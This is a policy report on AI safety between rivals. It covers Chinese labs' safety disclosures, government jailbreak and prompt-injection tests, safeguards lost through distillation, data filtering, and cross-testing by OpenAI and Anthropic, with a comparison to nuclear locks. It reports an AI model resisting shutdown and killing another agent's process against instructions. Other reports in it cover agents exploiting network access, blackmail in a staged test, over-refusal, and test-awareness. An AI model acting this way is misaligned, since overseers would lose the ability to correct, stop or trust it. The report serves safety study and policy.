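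*Nature*'s referees had asked for more detail, including about safety. A journal can apparently get a company to disclose more when the company wants to publish in it. But R1's weights had been public for eight months by then, and DeepSeek could not have withdrawn the copies people had already downloaded if the tests had gone badly.

DeepSeek did not keep up this level of disclosure. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* points out that the system card for V3.2, released in December 2025, mentioned no pre-release safety tests. The article accepts that DeepSeek may have tested the model privately, and says V3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous. But it warns that a developer needs to recognize when a model is dangerous before releasing the weights, because nobody can take them back.

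The research firm SemiAnalysis has since looked at how common such omissions are. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found a safety result specific to the model for 31 of them, or 3.6%, and only nine of those results were available by launch. It found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 models.

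The 3.6% figure makes the companies look somewhat worse than they are. Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains that SemiAnalysis did not count a main model's result toward its other sizes and versions. If a company tested its main model thoroughly and released it in six sizes, it would score one out of six. The total also includes 116 research models. The Indian Express notes that no comparable figure exists for American developers.

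SemiAnalysis also found that none of the major Chinese developers had released a frontier text model with published tests covering hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. The review period included V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Leading American companies have published safety reports for some of their major models, so their practices do differ.

The Chinese developers may still have run safety tests without publishing the results. DeepSeek says in a public document that it evaluates its models' safety, attacks them to find weaknesses and has internal systems for managing risk. Z.ai published no results on GLM-5.2's safeguards, but CAISI found that the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, so Z.ai had presumably done some safety training.

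Private testing can reduce risk if the developer acts on what it finds. But other developers learn nothing from it, and outsiders can't tell whether a company tested carefully or not at all. If American labs assume the worst, they may also use China as a reason to cut corners themselves, which Transformer lists among the harms of DeepSeek's silence.

Companies say a little more about what went wrong during training. In *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Colville reviewed Chinese labs' technical papers and found descriptions of AI agents exploiting network access that their test environments allowed, and in some cases crashing internal systems. None of the papers describes an agent escaping from a properly secured environment or attacking another organisation, as OpenAI's agents did. Chinese rules require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public.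 Z.ai published a list of software vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 had found, then removed it and said it would publish future findings through state databases.

### What outside tests found

CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek, in September 2025, found very weak safeguards. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had hidden in the material they were working with.

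Politics is one reason to be careful with these figures. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and the commerce secretary presented the results as proof of American dominance. Another reason is that, as TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* notes, CAISI ran the weights on local machines instead of using DeepSeek's own service, so any extra filtering there could not help. That makes the test unfair as a measure of DeepSeek's chatbot, but it is the right test of the danger from open weights, because someone planning an attack can download the model and run it without the filters.

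The same issue affects the July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, in which CAISI tested American models with their classifiers switched on and GLM-5.2 as bare weights. The results were better than DeepSeek's had been, but uneven:

- GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used publicly available jailbreaks.
- It never refused in ten longer tasks that asked it to develop working exploits without stating a malicious purpose.
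- It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than American ones.
- None of the 31 public hijacking attacks worked on it, though attacks designed specifically for it broke through sooner than they did with closed American models.

The pattern in the first two results suggests that Z.ai had trained the model to recognise requests that sound harmful. American developers have done this for some time, and it is fairly easy. Preventing a model from doing dangerous work that sounds routine is harder, and probably reduces the model's usefulness more, since security professionals do much the same work. Kimi K3 also helped with exploit development, and UK AISI and CAISI found that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks.

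Chinese developers' models differ a lot in how well they resist jailbreaks. TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge* reports tests by Holistic AI in which MiniMax M2 resisted every attempt, as Claude did, while a DeepSeek model resisted 87%, Moonshot's Kimi K2 42% and one of Alibaba's Qwen models 32%. Holistic AI sells AI testing, so it has a commercial interest in such results, and its attacks may have been easier than CAISI's. But a Chinese developer can evidently match American ones on at least one test of this kind, so the others' low scores probably reflect their priorities more than a lack of access to the methods.

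Recent evidence from within China suggests that DeepSeek is improving on safety. Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group with links to Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, released in October 2026, using DeepSeek's public service and paying for its own access. According to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, the model did better than earlier V4 versions in several tests, including scenarios involving blackmail and access to dangerous tools.

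The model still disabled software meant to shut it down in 39% of tests where it was warned of the shutdown. With explicit instructions to allow the shutdown, the figure dropped to 2%. In one long task, it stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite an instruction not to interfere. Fangcun warned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was in a test, so its normal behaviour could be worse. These results come from a Chinese group without CAISI's political incentives, and they concern the failures that alignment researchers worry about most.

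### Safety work inside China

Chinese companies have made safety promises similar to those of American companies. In December 2024, seventeen of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed commitments on red-teaming and openness about safety measures through the country's AI Industry Alliance. Zhipu had also signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, which called for signatories to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. METR counted twelve companies with a safety framework in December 2025, and none was Chinese, so Zhipu was by then ten months late.

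Researchers at the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, published a safety framework in July 2025. It sets "yellow lines", which are early warnings, and "red lines", which no model should cross, for dangers that include hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. These lines are similar to the capability thresholds in Anthropic's policy, which shows that the idea spread to China even though the main companies there did not publish frameworks of their own.

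The laboratory then applied these lines to about 20 Chinese and Western models and found that none had crossed a red line. Most had passed the yellow line for persuasion, and the laboratory could not rule out that most had done so for biological and chemical risks. The newsletter Import AI described the study's concerns and findings as strikingly similar to those of Western labs. The models' developers had no duty to respond to the study.

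Regular testing has government support too. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated think tank, started its AI safety benchmark in April 2024. The ChinAI newsletter's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes tests for coding models, agents and AI smartphones. ChinAI had earlier compared three Chinese safety benchmarks and found that CAICT's was by far the best maintained.

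China requires developers to test some aspects of safety. Since 2023, a company offering a generative AI service to the Chinese public has had to assess the service's security if it could influence public opinion. Under a 2024 technical standard, a model should refuse at least 95% of the test questions it ought to refuse and at most 5% of those it ought to answer. A developer with a public chatbot therefore almost certainly runs safety tests, even if it doesn't publish the results. But the standard mainly covers political content, discrimination, privacy and similar harms, so a model could pass and still be good at helping hackers.

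China's national committee for cybersecurity standards published a new AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2026. Arab 48 reports that it warns of models taking resources without permission, deceiving evaluators and hiding their abilities. According to SemiAnalysis, however, the framework imposes no duties that depend on how capable a model is. Chinese law focuses mainly on applications and their effects on users.

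Alignment ideas have clearly reached Chinese researchers and officials, and to a lesser extent Chinese models. The developers know about the techniques and can afford many of them, but they mostly lack a customer, regulator or investor who insists on tests for catastrophic risks. An American lab can't easily apply that pressure, but the Chinese government could, since it already enforces its content rules.

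### Distillation and the loss of safeguards

Distillation lets a developer acquire another company's capabilities without adopting its safeguards. If the developer asks the stronger "teacher" model mostly about programming, the training data for its own "student" model will contain few refusals, so the student has little chance to learn when to refuse. The student also doesn't inherit the teacher's classifiers or monitoring, because those run outside the model.

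In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this to Claude on a large scale. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges, and warned that the resulting models could lack its safeguards. It attributed over 13 million of those exchanges to MiniMax and about 150,000, or less than 1%, to DeepSeek. The three companies did not immediately respond to journalists' requests for comment. Outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's claims because it holds the account records.

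DeepSeek had already responded to a similar suspicion about OpenAI's models. It wrote in the *Nature* paper that it had not deliberately used synthetic data to pretrain the model underlying R1, but that some of the web pages it used contained answers from OpenAI's models. A developer can therefore train on another company's outputs from the internet without deliberately copying them.

An experiment in the opposite direction supports the claim that a student can lose its teacher's restrictions. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that CTGT, a San Francisco company, distilled a DeepSeek model into a smaller one for financial work. The DeepSeek model denied that there was evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while the student said there was. CTGT builds distilled models for customers, so it benefits if people believe that distillation removes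 censorship. The experiment also concerned political censorship rather than safety training, which might carry over better or worse.

A developer can use distillation to transfer good behaviour, because its choice of questions largely determines what the student model learns. Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek had used Claude to grade other models' answers, in effect as a reward model. A developer could use the same method to teach its model Claude's standards on dangerous requests.

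The Decoder suggests that distillation may help explain why Kimi K3 has so far trailed American models in hacking. Classifiers on the American models may block detailed answers about serious attacks, leaving a model trained on their outputs with few such answers to learn from. If so, a lab's misuse safeguards can slightly slow the spread of dangerous skills to a rival that never adopts those safeguards. Nobody has shown that this happened with Kimi K3, and a model can also learn hacking skills from public data and its developer's own reinforcement learning.

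### Safeguards that users can remove

A closed developer can watch for misuse, ban users, improve its classifiers and withdraw a model. AISI points out that a developer permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights. The developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests before release, but people who have the weights can often easily undo that training. CAISI therefore describes its tests of GLM-5.2's safeguards as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

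Low prices make this worse. At advertised rates, a long simulated attack cost AISI's testers about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and would have cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 71 attempts with DeepSeek, the weaker model, for the price of one with Claude.

Removable safeguards are mainly a problem for preventing misuse, because a terrorist has a good reason to remove a model's refusals. An ordinary business has no reason to make its agent deceive it or resist being shut down. Most users will run the model more or less as the developer released it, so alignment training can still prevent accidents. In the example with one dangerous system, the technique cut the risk from 10% to 6%. If half of that cut came from stopping deliberate misuse and every serious attacker removed the safeguard, adoption by an open-weight developer would cut the risk only to 8%, making the research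 less valuable than at a closed lab but still worth adopting.

### Filtering the pretraining data

A safeguard would be harder to remove if the model had never learned the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study by researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit that builds open models, AISI and other institutions. They chose knowledge related to biological weapons and filtered it out of the data before pretraining:

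1. A list of technical terms picked out documents that might contain dangerous material. Most documents contained few or none of these terms and needed no further check.
2. A classifier judged the remaining documents, so that the filter could keep harmless biology.
3. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the filtered data, and compared them with a model trained on unfiltered data.

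The filtered models did much worse on questions about biological threats, with no observed loss in unrelated abilities. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation used in training. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, had usually failed within a few dozen steps.

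Filtering knowledge about weapons out of training data is a rare example of a safety technique that a developer can release along with the weights and expect to last. Its alignment tax also looks low, so it does unusually well on two of the conditions for reaching a rival. OpenAI reported using a similar filter for its gpt-oss models. DeepSeek says it uses automatic filters and human review to deal with some problems in its data, but this general statement doesn't establish that it removes knowledge about weapons.

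A filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody supplies in the prompt or that it finds with a search tool. An attacker with more data and computing power than the researchers used might restore the missing knowledge. The researchers' models had only 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than current frontier models, and much larger models might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary science. The researchers also measured knowledge with test questions, which are only a proxy for whether a model could help somebody make a weapon.

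Adoption is also harder because a developer has to filter the data before pretraining, so it can't apply the technique to a finished model without repeating the most expensive stage. If the developer later distils a stronger model that has the missing knowledge, some of that knowledge could return. Filtering is less suited to limiting a model's hacking ability, because the relevant knowledge overlaps with the programming skills that customers pay for. It offers little protection against a model that deceives its users or resists shutdown, since those behaviours don't depend on a narrow set of facts that a developer could leave out.

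## Sharing nuclear weapon safety technology with rivals

Chinese developers can read most published alignment research, but some safety techniques are hard to apply from a paper alone. A rival may need the inventor's advice, and the inventor may worry about what else that advice would reveal. The United States has faced this choice with nuclear weapons. It explained one of its safety devices to the Soviet Union at the height of the Cold War, but thirty years later it refused to share the same kind of device with China, a much weaker rival.

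### Coded locks

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock built into a nuclear weapon. It blocks a step in arming the weapon until someone enters the right code, so a thief or a disobedient officer can't set the weapon off. The first PALs, from the early 1960s, were fairly simple combination locks. Later ones have codes of up to twelve digits, lock the user out after a few wrong guesses, and sit so deep inside the warhead that bypassing them is very hard.

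Permissive action links (PALs) only prevent unauthorised use. They don't stop a national leader from ordering an attack, and weapons need other devices to keep a fire or a plane crash from causing a nuclear explosion.

The United States first wanted permissive action links (PALs), locks that prevent unauthorized use, for its own nuclear weapons. In 1960 members of Congress visiting NATO bases in Europe found American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft with very few American guards, and in 1962 President Kennedy ordered PALs for the weapons assigned to NATO forces. The United States also had a selfish reason to want good locks on Soviet weapons, because a Soviet officer acting without orders could start a war that would kill millions of Americans. The locks would not increase the range or explosive power of those weapons.

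Locks have some military value because a government that trusts them may spread its weapons more widely and keep more of them ready to fire, which is a form of risk compensation.

### What the United States shared

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who also writes the ChinAI newsletter, studied decisions of this kind in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024). The main American ones were:

| Recipient | Shared | Withheld | Result |
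|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, early 1960s | The idea and basic design of PALs | Details of American warheads | The Soviet Union had its own locks later, but it is unclear how much the American information helped |
| Russia, 1990s | Equipment for guarding and moving warheads, and joint work by weapons laboratories | Secret warhead designs | Security improved at many sites, but most of the cooperation had ended by 2015 |
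| China, 1990s | Some methods of guarding and accounting for nuclear material | PAL technology | Laboratory exchanges stopped in 1999 |
| Pakistan, after 2001 | Almost $100 million of training and equipment by 2007 | PAL technology | A senior Pakistani scientist has said its warheads have coded locks, which outsiders can't confirm |

The United States needed very little contact with the Soviet Union to share the idea of PALs. John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described them in a public speech in December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis. Soviet engineers could use the idea to design locks for their own weapons. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine had thousands of nuclear warheads on its territory, but Moscow kept the launch codes, so central control held when it was badly needed. But Soviet leaders had their own reasons to distrust local commanders and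 might have built such controls without American advice.

Helping Russia in the 1990s was much more involved. American and Russian weapons scientists visited each other's laboratories and worked together on keeping warheads safe in storage and transport. They had some practice working together from the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, in which the United States and the Soviet Union measured explosions at each other's nuclear test sites.

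Siegfried Hecker, who directed the American weapons laboratory Los Alamos until 1997, describes China as a latecomer to every area of nuclear cooperation and eager to learn, while the United States was pre-eminent in all of them (Hecker, 2026, *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*). Chinese scientists were interested in PALs, but by the 1990s a good PAL was so closely tied to the rest of the warhead that explaining one could have revealed how American warheads worked. In 1999 a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs, and the exchanges between laboratories ended.

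Some cooperation later resumed, and in 2016 the two countries opened a nuclear security centre near Beijing. According to NTI, a nuclear security non-profit, strategic competition has since derailed official engagement. Experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States feared that militants might seize a Pakistani nuclear weapon. It gave Pakistan helicopters, night-vision equipment and radiation detectors, none of which required Americans to see inside a warhead. The Bush administration decided that legal restrictions ruled out sharing permissive action links (PALs). Pakistani officials were also wary, because they suspected that American technology might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons.

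### Why it shared some things and withheld others

Ding argues that whether a government shares safety technology with a rival depends on how complex the technology is. A government can describe a simple device in a speech and leave the rival to build it. With a complex device, the rival also needs practical know-how that people usually learn by working together. Scientists from the two sides then have to meet often and discuss details, and each conversation could expose a secret. So a government may refuse to help even when it wants its rival's weapons to be safer.

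This helps explain why the United States was more open in 1962 with the Soviet Union, its most dangerous enemy, than it was with China in the 1990s. But the recipients changed over the same decades that PALs became more complex, so it is hard to separate the effect of complexity from the other differences.

Russia is the most useful case for comparing explanations, because the United States helped it even though the help was complex and required close contact. The United States may have risked less by helping Russia, because Russian designers were already about as good as American ones, while Chinese designers could have learned a great deal from a leak. It may also have acted out of fear, since the Soviet collapse had made the theft of a warhead seem an urgent danger. Earlier joint work may have built enough trust for scientists to manage the contact safely. Domestic politics and law probably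 mattered too, especially for Pakistan and for China after the spying allegations.

The recipient also has to want the technology. Britain, America's closest nuclear ally, chose not to use PALs. The BBC reported in 2007 that until 1998 the Royal Air Force had armed its nuclear bombs with a key like one for a bicycle lock. Even a country that installs the locks may not use them properly. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer, claimed that the Air Force had for years set the unlocking code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force denied this.

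### Which AI safety work rivals could share

The United States and China share a similar interest in AI safety. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that a race between the two could end with humans losing control of AI, whichever country was ahead. They want the United States to work on AI safety both alone and with others.

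Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, cite Ding's study and try to work out which kinds of AI safety research governments could share as easily as the early PALs. They consider four ways in which cooperation could backfire:

- It could make the most capable AI systems more capable still. RLHF, for example, improves a model's performance as well as its safety.
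- It could help the rival catch up or pull ahead.
- It could expose other secrets. To judge how much damage an AI system's hacking could do, researchers may need to know the weaknesses of their own country's infrastructure.
- It could give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in software that both sides use.

They then apply these criteria to four areas of work:

| Area | Example | Why it may be safe to share | What could go wrong |
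|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a developer used to train a model | Checking a claim rarely makes a model more capable | Inspectors could learn about a data centre's hardware and security, or a partner could plant a backdoor that lets it fake compliance |
| Protocols | A common standard for reporting AI incidents | The parties mostly write down what they already know | Governments may push for standards that favour their own companies |
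| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster for safety research | General testing software reveals few secrets | People can use the same computers and software to build more capable or harmful systems |
| Evaluations | A test of a model's hacking ability | Tests for false or biased content are not very sensitive | Methods for drawing out a model's full abilities can also improve it, and some tests involve military secrets |

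Bucknall and colleagues think verification and protocols are easier areas for cooperation than infrastructure and evaluations, though they don't rule out the last two. But a project's details matter more than which area it belongs to. For example, developing a chip that can prove what it was used for might require deep knowledge of a country's existing hardware, so it could have the same problem as a modern PAL. The partners could reduce the danger of backdoors by developing their tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

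These judgements come from reasoning about each area, since there has been little such cooperation between the two governments to learn from. Bucknall and colleagues also assess only the risks of sharing and leave the benefits of each area for later work. This gap matters because the areas they consider safest do the least to make any particular model safer. Verification can support an agreement to build AI carefully, but it doesn't provide a way to do so. The four areas don't include training methods that make a model behave better.

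Researchers have cooperated far more than governments have. American and Chinese researchers work together on AI more than researchers from any other two countries. China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

### Where the comparison fails

The United States could decide whether to reveal how a PAL worked, but alignment researchers have already published many of their methods. Any rival can use those methods, and a government can no longer keep them secret. The closest match to Ding's cases is therefore help that isn't in published papers, such as undisclosed training details or advice on a particular model.

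An alignment method can also make an AI system more useful, whereas a PAL didn't make a bomb more powerful. This gives a rival a stronger reason to adopt the method, but it also gives the inventor a reason to withhold it. The strength of the inventor's reason depends on what it fears. Suppose, with invented figures, that one lab has a 60% chance of building the single dangerous system, its rival has a 40% chance, and the method cuts the risk from 10% to 6%. If only the first lab uses the method, the expected risk is 7.6%. If both use it, the risk is 6% whichever lab builds the system, so sharing would reduce the risk even if it helped the rival win. Sharing could increase the risk overall if it sped up both labs and that added more than 1.6 points. A government that mainly fears losing to the other country would still have a reason to refuse to share.

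Applying a method to a new model can take a lot of work, which makes alignment more like a modern PAL than an early one. Automation may reduce that work. In Anthropic's experiments, AI agents found training methods for other models with little human help, and Anthropic published the code. A rival that can run such agents may not need help from the inventor's staff. But agents that are good at alignment research are probably good at other AI research too, so a government might consider them more sensitive than the methods they find.

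Engineers can test a lock on a nuclear weapon by entering the wrong code, but there is no equally simple test of whether a model is aligned, especially if the model can recognise when it is being tested. Pakistan was suspicious of the locks, and a country that accepted a rival's alignment method would find it even harder to check that the method worked and contained nothing harmful.

### The US–China dialogue

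Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start a government dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* by CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Officials discussed AI again during trade talks in September, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive.

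At a summit in Washington later that month, the two presidents agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI. The dialogue would next meet in November. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), while China's foreign ministry calls it the China-US AI Dialogue.

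The incident channel could be valuable if AI agents from one country broke into computers in the other, as OpenAI's agents have done to several organisations. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes researcher Christopher LaRoche, who pointed out that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not under deliberate attack. An investor quoted in the article asked whether the agreement defines an "incident" and who would answer at each end. Bucknall and colleagues had suggested a common definition as a suitable subject for cooperation, and agreeing on one would expose very few secrets.

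Sharing safety methods would go further. Before the November meeting, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. General advice about when and how to test would count as a protocol, which Bucknall and colleagues consider fairly safe to share. The tests themselves would be more useful but more sensitive.

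Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* says that the Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI, but that the leaders announced no major breakthrough.

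The most specific result concerned military AI. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent describes an understanding that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. This is broader than the agreement Xi and President Biden reached in November 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks, so other governments have only Bessent's description of it.

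News reports from Shenzhen don't mention any exchange of tests, training methods or other safety technology, though officials may have discussed these privately. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent also said that keeping American labs ahead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The United States kept competing with the Soviet Union after explaining PALs to it, so rivalry alone doesn't rule out technical help. A safety method would be easiest to share if Chinese engineers could apply it from a written description, as Soviet engineers could with the first locks.

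## Testing models that someone else built

Researchers can test another company's model without persuading that company to change how it trains its models. But they need access to the model, and the company decides how much to give them.

| Level of access | What testers can study | What usually stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Answers from a released model, sometimes with its filters relaxed | The model's private reasoning, its training and any unreleased model |
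| Pre-release or internal access | A model that customers can't use yet, sometimes including its reasoning | Most of the company's data and decisions |
| Embedded evaluator | Training, internal documents and staff, much as an employee could | Whatever the company withholds, or shows them but won't let them publish |

More access makes a fault easier to find, but the developer still decides whether to fix it and whether to release the model in the meantime.

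### What two rivals found in each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's released models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both used the public API, and each relaxed some external filters that would have interfered with the other's tests. The results therefore apply to the models themselves. Products such as ChatGPT have extra filters and instructions, so they may behave better.

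*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. The main tool was an AI agent that played the user and was built on a version of Opus 4 that would go along with harmful requests. Starting from 250 prompts, the agent led each model through long and unusual conversations. A Claude judge then scored the transcripts, usually without being told which model had produced them. OpenAI (2025) published its half on the same day in August.

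| Tester | What it tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Helping with serious crimes | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often gave detailed help when their instructions encouraged it; o3 and Sonnet 4 were much more cautious |
| Anthropic | Refusing harmless requests | o3 did this in about 4% of extreme scenarios, Sonnet 4 in less than 1% |
| Anthropic | Sycophancy | Every model except o3 had some trouble with it |
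| Anthropic | Blackmail in a staged scenario | o3 did it in 9% of samples, o4-mini in 1% |
| OpenAI | Making up facts | The Claude models refused up to 70% of questions, and their accuracy was low when they did answer |
| OpenAI | Resisting jailbreaks | The Claude models did worse than o3 and o4-mini |
| OpenAI | Keeping a password secret | o3, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 all had perfect scores |

Neither company came out clearly ahead, and Anthropic found none of the models severely misaligned. It was more worried about misuse and sycophancy than about sabotage.

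Anthropic and OpenAI had trouble testing each other's models fairly. Anthropic had built its software for Claude, so OpenAI's models had to use tools by writing commands as ordinary text. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with this in about 6% of transcripts. Anthropic left out o3-pro because it didn't work with the software, and it couldn't run any test that required reading a model's private reasoning. This matters because a model's reasoning may show that it has recognised a test. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, the Claude models looked worse than o3 until OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader.

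It is also hard to identify a model improvement that the exchange caused. OpenAI said GPT-5 was substantially better on sycophancy, made-up facts and misuse. But it released GPT-5 in early August, about a month after the tests ended, so it had probably done most of the work before they ended. OpenAI also said that Anthropic's findings generally matched problems it was already working on. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 had improved significantly on misuse and moderately on sycophancy, but it did not credit OpenAI's tests. Both companies said they had learned from the exchange, and Anthropic used it to improve its own testing tools.

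Anthropic expects such exchanges to remain a small part of its safety testing because they take so much organising. It sees more promise in publishing tests, and has released several, including SHADE-Arena, which measures whether a model can carry out a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. A developer that distrusts Anthropic can run a published test in private, which makes adoption easier but also lets the developer keep a bad result to itself.

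### The proposed cross-testing agreement

OpenAI and Anthropic later discussed making cross-testing a legal obligation. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* revealed the talks in September 2026 and reported that they took place before that summer's hacking incidents. According to 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of that report, each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models but not its unreleased ones. Both would have promised not to keep the other's data.

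Reports disagree about what happened next. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) described the negotiations as ongoing on 22 September. Two days later, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that the companies had abandoned the deal for unknown reasons after reaching the contract stage. Ehsan relied on a podcast's summary of other reporting, so the article is weak evidence that the companies abandoned the deal. Neither article describes a signed agreement.

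Ehsan suggests some reasons why a company might withdraw from cross-testing. A tester learns where its rival's model breaks, and could use the model's answers for distillation. A competitor's written warning would also be damaging evidence in court if the company released the model anyway and somebody was hurt. Elon Musk, who proposed a similar scheme, said the liability in such a case would be enormous. He meant this as an argument for cross-testing, since it would give a company a strong reason to act on a warning. But a company's lawyers could just as easily treat the liability as a reason to refuse cross-testing.

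Even if the companies sign, the agreement as reported could not stop a release, because it covers only models already on sale.

### What antitrust law allows

American antitrust law bars competitors from agreeing to restrict competition, which complicates some kinds of safety cooperation. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption so they could slow development together. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson suspected the companies of wanting to protect themselves from competition. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that in the same month, OpenAI's policy chief said it needed no waiver for its safety work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

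The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because "safety cooperation" covers very different activities. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* compares AI with cybersecurity. In 2014 federal officials said that companies could usually share technical information about cyber threats, as long as they weren't exchanging information about prices, output or business plans. Details of a model's vulnerabilities are similar to that technical information. An agreement about when to release a model, or how much to spend on training it, is much closer to an agreement to limit output.

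Cross-testing should therefore be fairly safe. A contract that let one company veto another's release would be much riskier, even though it would do more to prevent harm. The worry about competition is substantive. aicentral argues in *The “Safety” Cartel* that a company that helps set a safety threshold gains some influence over when a competitor's model can reach the market.

The law on collaboration between competitors is still less clear than companies would like. The government withdrew its general guidelines in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026. The Justice Department is reportedly considering guidance on AI safety, and a company can already ask it to review a specific plan. But a favorable answer doesn't prevent private lawsuits. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) mentions a new lawsuit that accuses leading AI developers of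 coordinating to slow progress.

Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow antitrust exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Lawyers and economists are still debating whether anyone needs one. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors that question in mid-November.

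### Government testers and open tools

A government body can test every company's models without competing with any of them. AISI, which the British government set up in 2023, relies on developers to give it access voluntarily, often before release. It publishes some of its findings. Its staff can specialise in dangers such as hacking and biological weapons, and can compare models from different companies on the same tests.

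AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 show how useful outside testing can be. Mythos was the first model to complete the whole 32-step attack on AISI's simulated company network, which it did in three of ten attempts. The result gave other governments and businesses an independent reason to take Anthropic's warnings seriously. It didn't prove that Mythos could break into a well-protected company, because the simulated network had no defenders looking for intruders.

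Anthropic decided who could use Mythos Preview, and limited it to selected organisations, including members of a consortium that searches important software for vulnerabilities. AISI could not have stopped Anthropic from releasing the model generally. If Anthropic had refused to provide the model to AISI, AISI would have had to wait until it could get access like any other customer.

AISI also helps people who never get early access. Since 2024 it has offered Inspect, a free software framework for building and running tests on many companies' models. A common framework should reduce the kind of trouble Anthropic had with software built for Claude, and OpenAI asked for more standardisation after the 2025 exchange. In 2025 AISI also launched the Alignment Project, which gives grants and computing power to outside researchers. These researchers can develop methods without speeding up the race,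 but the methods still have to reach a frontier developer.

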